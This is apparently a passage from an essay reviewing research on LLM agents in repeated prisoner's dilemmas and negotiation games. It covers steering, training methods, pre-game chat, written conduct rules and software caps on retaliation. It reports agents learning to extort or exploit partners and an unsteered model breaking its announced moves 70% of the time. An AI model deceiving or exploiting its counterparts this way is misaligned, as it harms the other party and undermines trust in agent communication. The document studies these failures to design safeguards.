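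That kindness lengthens the agent's sentence when its partner is hostile. In this game, players serve 1 year each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection, and a player that cooperates alone serves 5. Cooperating with a permanent defector 44% of the time adds almost 9 years to the agent's sentence over ten rounds. The defector also does worse than it would by cooperating, serving about 1.7 years a round instead of 1. A partner that cares only about its own sentence therefore has no reason to defect permanently, but one that wants to harm the agent can do so by defecting every round.

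Two agents steered toward agreeableness served 60% fewer years in total than the unsteered pair. Agreeable agents paired with agents that had other traits tended to serve more years than their partners. Steering agents toward agreeableness may therefore suit a company whose agents deal only with one another, but it is riskier for agents that meet outsiders.

The prompts named the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so an agreeable model may have chosen "cooperate" partly because it is the friendlier word. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) avoided this by calling the moves "green" and "blue". He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some with a recognizable meaning.

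One feature in Llama 3 8B responds to mentions of good and bad faith. Steering toward it brought the average chance of defection to 47%, while steering away from it brought the chance to 75%. Chojnacki reports this as a reduction of 28 percentage points, but the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so steering toward the feature lowered defection by about 23 points from that baseline. A feature's name is a poor guide to its effect, since in the smaller Gemma-2B a feature for "trust" hardly changed anything, whereas one for "sacrifice" had a large effect.

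These results are averages over all 64 possible histories of three rounds, including those in which the partner always defected. The model did not play against a live partner, so a drop in defection could mean that it cooperated more with friendly partners, that it became easier to exploit, or both. This kind of steering should reduce retaliation in both mirrors and reciprocators, but its effect, like that of fixed generosity, does not depend on why the partner defected.

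### Training for conditional cooperation

Training could in principle produce an agent that cooperates with cooperators and resists everyone else, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, every model trained through self-play to maximize its own reward ended up greedy, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

In the paper's next experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B was trained with Advantage Alignment, which adds one term to the usual learning rule. The term reinforces actions that benefit the partner if the agent has been doing well lately, and actions that harm the partner if the agent has been doing badly. Because the term depends on the effects of moves rather than their names, it trains something closer to reciprocity than to copying, though it doesn't account for intentions.

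In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with cooperative scripts, and lost only the first round to a permanent defector. In a harder game, players divided items that were often worth more to one of them than to the other. Two trained agents earned about 110 points each, compared with 82.5 each for two greedy agents. Against a greedy partner, a trained agent earned 82.0 points and the partner earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator would have earned 68.3 against the same partner, which would have earned 141.7. But the trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators instead of fully reciprocating, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 103.

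Prompting an untrained model to play by rules like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the games about dividing items. This is probably again because the cooperative move can be different for each player. If the partner claims few hats because hats are worth little to it, an agent that values them highly shouldn't copy the claim.

The paper also trained new agents to beat the finished ones. This approach had beaten GPT-OSS-120B, but here the challengers learned to cooperate because nothing else earned them more. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a language model can cooperate without being easy to exploit. However, the training was unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy behavior, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. The tests also did not include accidental defections. Since the trained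 agents play much like tit-for-tat, two copies might well get stuck retaliating against each other after one.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler approach of varying the training partners. Their agents were small networks that process sequences of moves, not language models. Each agent played half of its 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen rules. The agents received no label showing which kind of partner they had.

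The agents learned to cooperate with one another, but they ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner or knew who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain that varied partners force an agent to work out its partner's rule during the game and adapt to it. Adapting leaves the agent open to extortion, and other learners discover how to extort it. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation, and training strengthens this cooperation.

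The researchers checked these steps separately. In one check, they stopped an adaptable agent from learning further and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to take an unfair share. A perfect mirror would have been safe from this, because it forces equal average scores in this game. Training on varied partners therefore encourages cooperation within a population that is still learning, but an agent that has stopped learning might be exploitable once deployed.

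Training agents only against copies of themselves seems riskier than training them against varied partners, but variety isn't always enough. The Qwen agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies* became greedy when they trained without the extra term against older versions of themselves, perhaps because those versions were too much alike.

### Talking before playing

Conversation is one of the most effective ways to increase cooperation between people, and it also works between people and a model. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without communication, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. The rate rose to 84% when they could chat with it once before each game, and to 85% when they could chat before every round.

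The experiment doesn't test pairs of AI agents, and I doubt the result would carry over to them. GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively in at least nine games out of ten, with or without a conversation, so the people had more room to improve. When cooperation broke down, a person had nearly always defected first. Two copies of GPT-5.2 would probably open cooperatively anyway, so a conversation would add little.

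AI agents would be more likely to need help after a mistake. All the players in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment saw each other's moves accurately, so it could not test whether a conversation repairs a misunderstanding. The results are some cause for concern, since tit-for-tat best described GPT-5.2's play and the model punished defections for longer than people did.

A message can improve a mirror's opening move but can't change its response to a defection. A reciprocator can also use a message to learn that a defection was a fault, if it has reason to believe the sender. Models can't safely assume that other models' messages are true. When Ong and colleagues let players announce their moves, the unsteered Mistral-Nemo broke its word 70% of the time. Steering toward agreeableness reduced this to 0–10%, but an agent can't check whether its partner's developer has done the same.

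### Written rules of conduct

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The effect of any rule about hostile agents would depend heavily on its wording. A model that mirrors its partner could follow a rule to be courteous to courteous agents and guarded with hostile ones, so that rule wouldn't prevent a spiral. But copying alone wouldn't be enough to follow a rule to check first whether a hostile act was an accident, and never to reply more severely than necessary.

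A test of compliance should therefore include cases in which an agent that mirrors its partner would break the rule. The researcher could script a partner that sends a hostile message and, in half of the cases, give the model a log showing that a fault caused the message. The test should also vary the principal's instructions, because they could undermine a developer's rule as easily as one added sentence made the models tested by Pal and colleagues defect.

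### Limits built into the software

The software around an agent can enforce some protections without the agent having to understand anything. The theory suggests how to set them, but the figures that follow are calculations, not results from tests on AI agents.

The simplest remedy is to cap the severity of the agent's response. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) propose a response of tanh(κ*x*), where *x* is how far the partner's behavior departs from what the agent expected and κ is the agent's sensitivity. The response is nearly proportional to small departures and never exceeds 1. They tested their model in simulations with 15,625 combinations of settings and compared it with the history of Apple's App Store, but did not test it on AI agents.

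An upper limit keeps a conflict from growing forever, but a small provocation can still lead to a serious conflict. Suppose two agents reply this way and κ is 1.5. A hostile act of severity 0.1 draws a reply of 0.15, the severity passes 0.5 with the fifth reply, and the agents settle at about 0.86. If κ is below 1, the same provocation dies out.

Capping each reply relative to the act it answers is therefore safer. If both agents reply with at most 90% of the severity they perceive, the severity of a conflict halves in about seven replies. The cap should also allow for misjudgment. If both agents perceive hostile acts as 10% worse than they were, halving takes about 69 replies with a 90% cap but only five or six with an 80% cap. A cap should work on both mirrors and reciprocators. It is easy to apply to prices or quantities but hard to apply to threats, because someone has to estimate how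 severe they are.

A pause alone doesn't change what a mirroring agent does, because it will copy the same last move an hour later. The pause helps if the software uses the time to check the delivery log, or if the agent then cooperates once regardless of what its partner did. When two mirroring agents are alternating between cooperation and defection, one such move from the agent that was about to defect ends the cycle.

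The software could also call in a human after, say, three retaliations in a row, counting both sides. With a 1% error rate on each side, two mirrors playing simultaneously would have an accident about every 50 rounds, and almost every accident would lead to a call. If the agents exchange hundreds of messages a day, the human probably couldn't consider each call carefully. If both agents also forgave one defection in three, most echoes would end by themselves, and calls would come only about every 170 rounds. A hostile partner could still stop an agent's business by provoking it on purpose, so the agent should be able to continue with routine orders while it waits for a decision.
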